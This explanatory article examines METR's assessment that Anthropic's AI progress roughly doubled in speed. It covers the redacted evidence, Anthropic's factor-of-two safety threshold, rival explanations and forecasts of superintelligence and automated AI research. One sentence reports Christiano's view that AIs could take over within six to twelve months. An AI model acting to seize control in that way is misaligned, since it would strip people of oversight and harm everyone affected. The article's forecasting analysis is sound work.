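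A model with a 12-hour horizon can do tasks that would take a person 12 hours, though it fails half the time. People also misread the 12 hours as how long the model works, but AI usually finishes much faster than a person would. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

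### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had inside access to Anthropic for its assessment of the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked there from August 12 to October 29. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use AI models for free.

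The public part of the case relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such an index combines scores on many tests into a single number by estimating how difficult each test is and how capable each model is. According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) gives the recent trend as 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025.

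AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's own conclusion covers only tasks with clear instructions and answers. Like chess ratings, the index has no natural unit, so the size of the measured speed-up depends partly on the choice of scale.

The estimate depends on which models are in the sample. Including unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) With models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than other companies do. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data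 gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR settled on about two, but said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR says the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. METR adds that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

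Most people therefore have to rely on METR's judgment more than on its data. METR disclosed some reasons for caution about that judgment. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticized the redactions. Halfway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

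The redactions matter partly because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a factor of two. It applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August, Anthropic's public report said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa 2026) says the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

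METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR quotes this statement in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), but judges from METR's report that Anthropic seems to have crossed the threshold already. The measurements are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so choosing the wording in August meant choosing whether to risk declaring the threshold crossed too early or too late.

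### What made progress faster?

Bot Mutiny reports that METR guesses AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration, but it thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, its own effect is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7.

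In a November comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous LessWrong writer offered a different explanation, that Anthropic may simply have got the benefit of a new training method a year later than OpenAI did. The pace of progress across the industry had already doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI began training models to reason step by step. That speed-up was visible in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's, which sped up by about the same amount in late 2025. If AI's help with coding had caused a second doubling, the best models should now be improving at four times the original rate, but they are not improving that fast.

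Nostalgebraist's explanation fits the published slope about as well as METR's does, so the slope alone gives little reason to prefer either. If the speed-up is a delayed benefit from one training method, as nostalgebraist suggests, Anthropic's progress should stay on a straight line or slow down as the method is used up, while METR's explanation, growing help from AI, implies that the line should steepen again. METR's redacted evidence may already favor one explanation, but outsiders can't check it.

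An industry can also appear to speed up when no company in it is growing faster, because the fastest-growing companies become a larger part of the total. In the spring of 2026, Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies had grown 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year so far in 2026. OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. Anthropic's growth later slowed to about 47% in the third quarter, a rate of less than fivefold a year, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026).

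Tadepalli accepts that AI helped but gives it a smaller share. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but researchers also use computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. One model he uses is

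software progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the effect, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half. Separating labor from spending on experiments matters for an intelligence explosion, because better software can't by itself produce more chips. This is true even if AI also caused the extra spending by making the experiments worthwhile.

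### Seven months ahead, or twice as fast

The graph of Anthropic's progress may contain a jump as well as a change of slope. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organizations, because it was so good at hacking. Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. The newsletter article *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) covers the model's abilities more generally. If the model made eight months of progress in two, the jump was about six months.

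After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic credited this advance to human research and said that earlier models had not helped significantly. So the best candidate for a sudden jump in 2026 seems to have had an ordinary cause. Dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits METR's graph quite well, but METR says that a jump with no change of slope does not.

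AI Impacts counted a jump as moderate only if it equaled at least ten years of earlier progress. The Mythos jump was about one-seventeenth as large. A year at double speed puts Anthropic one year ahead of its old trend, but that gain is spread over several models, each only slightly ahead of the one before. At one doubling every 131 days, a ten-year jump in task length would multiply a 12-hour horizon by almost 250 million, to more than 300,000 years of round-the-clock work.

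A lasting change of pace can matter far more than a jump of this size. The next table shows how many years ahead of the old trend AI would be in three hypothetical cases. In the last column, progress runs at twice the old pace in the first year, and the pace doubles each year after that.

| Years since the change | One jump of seven months | Pace doubles once | Pace doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
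| 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3 | 11 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 5 | 57 |

The two right-hand columns are identical after one year, which is about as much data as METR has. To study whether AI capabilities had accelerated, Epoch AI fitted straight lines, lines with a break, and several curves that keep getting steeper. A line with a break and a steepening curve can fit the same recent points but give very different forecasts for 2029.

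### Ten times the labor

Cotra, who did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks a doubling of progress implies a much larger effect on researchers.

Models improve through better software and more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. For the total to double from two to four while compute still contributes one, software has to contribute three. If compute contributes only half a unit throughout, software has to contribute 2.5. Allowing for AI's uncertain share, Cotra assumes that software progress became two to three times as fast.

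Researchers also need experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally and the supply of experiments has not increased, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labor. Making progress two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labor.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the figure to perhaps tenfold. Cotra describes this as a researcher living through ten days for each day that passes for everyone else. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would get in one another's way.

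Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold, which is close to Cotra's estimate. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and Cotra's estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. If Anthropic also expanded experiments, as Tadepalli suggests, and did so by the same factor as labor, each would have to grow only two- to threefold at the second step.

In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a fourfold speed-up of this kind very unlikely. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote it, expected AI research to go only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher could do, though others at METR disagreed. Kwa based this on Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code a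 day as in 2021–2024, and assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

### The November forecasts

Cotra writes in the title of the next step that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". A calculation like Yudkowsky's for chip researchers shows how the forecast can become so short. Anthropic made the last two years' worth of progress in one year. If the pace doubles after every two years' worth of progress, the next two years' worth takes six months, the following two take three months, then six weeks, and the infinite series fits into one more year. The result depends on each improvement doubling the pace again, which happens only if returns to research are above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration and stay there.

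The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, also moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI puts the world five months ahead of that scenario. Unless companies or governments deliberately slow down, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which roughly means AI that a company would rather have with no human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50% chance before 2029. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

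They reached the 2027 date in several ways.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's skill at choosing research directions in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each index point on research | July or December 2027 |
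| Use their earlier model, but keep only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all five rows rely on information from one company. The last row also relies on a model that had just made a bad forecast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of it gave a probability below 4% to a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. Keeping only the runs that match therefore means discarding more than 96% of them and trusting the rest. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge this fairly openly and discuss what may have gone wrong with the model.

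How much the measured speed-up should change a person's forecast depends on what they already expected. Mowshowitz was hardly surprised, since six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least a factor of 1.5. Others changed their minds more. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that Christiano thinks AIs could take over within six to 12 months. Part of the article is about the many skeptics.

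Davidson treats earlier automation and an intelligence explosion as separate questions. He considers the report strong evidence that AI will soon do all AI research, because AI already contributes more, and is improving faster, than he thought. For what happens afterwards, he looks at a loop in which a higher index score provides more research labor, more labor increases total research effort, and more effort raises the score again.

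He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he did, because two years' worth of index points brought far more labor than he would have guessed. He raised his estimate of the second link, where a shortage of experiments could hold everything back, only slightly. People who doubt that AI caused the speed-up still have to explain it. If labor did not grow much, each unit of effort produced more progress than expected and the third link must be stronger, unless hiring or computing power for experiments increased sharply, as Tadepalli suspects.

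### Real work at OpenAI and Google

Every forecast so far assumes that higher test scores mean more useful work. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues that the gain in useful work is much smaller than forecasters suppose. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares the length of task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time, as inferred from test scores, with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own research. For the same models, the test-based length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models of September 2026, Naam infers a length of 26.7 hours from tests, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply that AI achieved 80% success only on real tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

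Naam's explanation is that test designers favor tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. He adds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from tests predict.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that in October the company's AI agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

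These figures support Naam on the level of ability. An AI that succeeds at 46% of tasks lasting around three hours has a 50% horizon of roughly two hours. In February, when models were weaker, METR had already estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. But that gap is about sixfold, or somewhat more for newer models, which is far smaller than Naam's 133-fold. Much of Naam's larger ratio comes from requiring 80% success, where real work differs most from tests.

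Some of the gap may also come from tasks nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses. If a tenth of the tasks are impossible, AI has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall.

OpenAI's figures fit his argument about the rate of improvement less well. In March, the agents had completed only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. If success falls with task length along the usual S-shaped curve, passing through 80% at 12 minutes and 46% at three hours, then going from 23% to 46% corresponds to a roughly sixfold increase in task length in seven months. METR's 131-day doubling would give a threefold increase. This calculation is crude because researchers may have given the agents different tasks in October than in March. If Naam is also right that the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time barely changed after June, AI improved mainly at longer tasks while remaining unreliable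 at short ones.

Unreliable help still saves time, but it seems unlikely to save nine-tenths of it. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task, spends 15 minutes checking the result and does the task personally if the agent failed. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time, this takes about 1.9 hours on average, so the work goes 1.6 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, the agent would have to succeed 98% of the time. Researchers can do better by giving the agent a hint and letting it try again, or by running experiments they would never have had time for. Naam also considers the objection that Anthropic's models may be better at research than OpenAI's, but complains that nobody can tell because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data.

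### Which trend has to break?

Before October 2025, predicting that Anthropic would double its pace meant predicting a break in the trend. That break seems to have happened, although it was smaller across the industry as a whole. A return to Anthropic's old pace would now be another break. There are reasonable grounds to expect one, such as a training method whose benefits run out, but the trend alone no longer supports that forecast.

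Cotra points out that AI's contribution must keep rising to sustain progress at double speed, because Anthropic's human workforce is still growing at about its old rate while the easy ideas run out faster. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding makes a sudden slowdown less likely, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks.

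Predictions that compounding will produce superintelligence within a year depend on the trend accelerating again, which the published data do not yet show. The straight-line forecast from Lifland and colleagues depends instead on a reliable way to convert index points into research skill, and the figures from OpenAI and Google are a reason to doubt that anyone has one.

A forecaster can also extrapolate from OpenAI's record of real work. The odds of success on a two-to-four-hour task rose 2.9-fold in the seven months to October. If they rise by the same factor every seven months, OpenAI's agents will complete about 71% of such tasks in May 2027 and 87% in December 2027. This would require no break from the trend, and the agents would still fail about one in eight of these tasks in December 2027.
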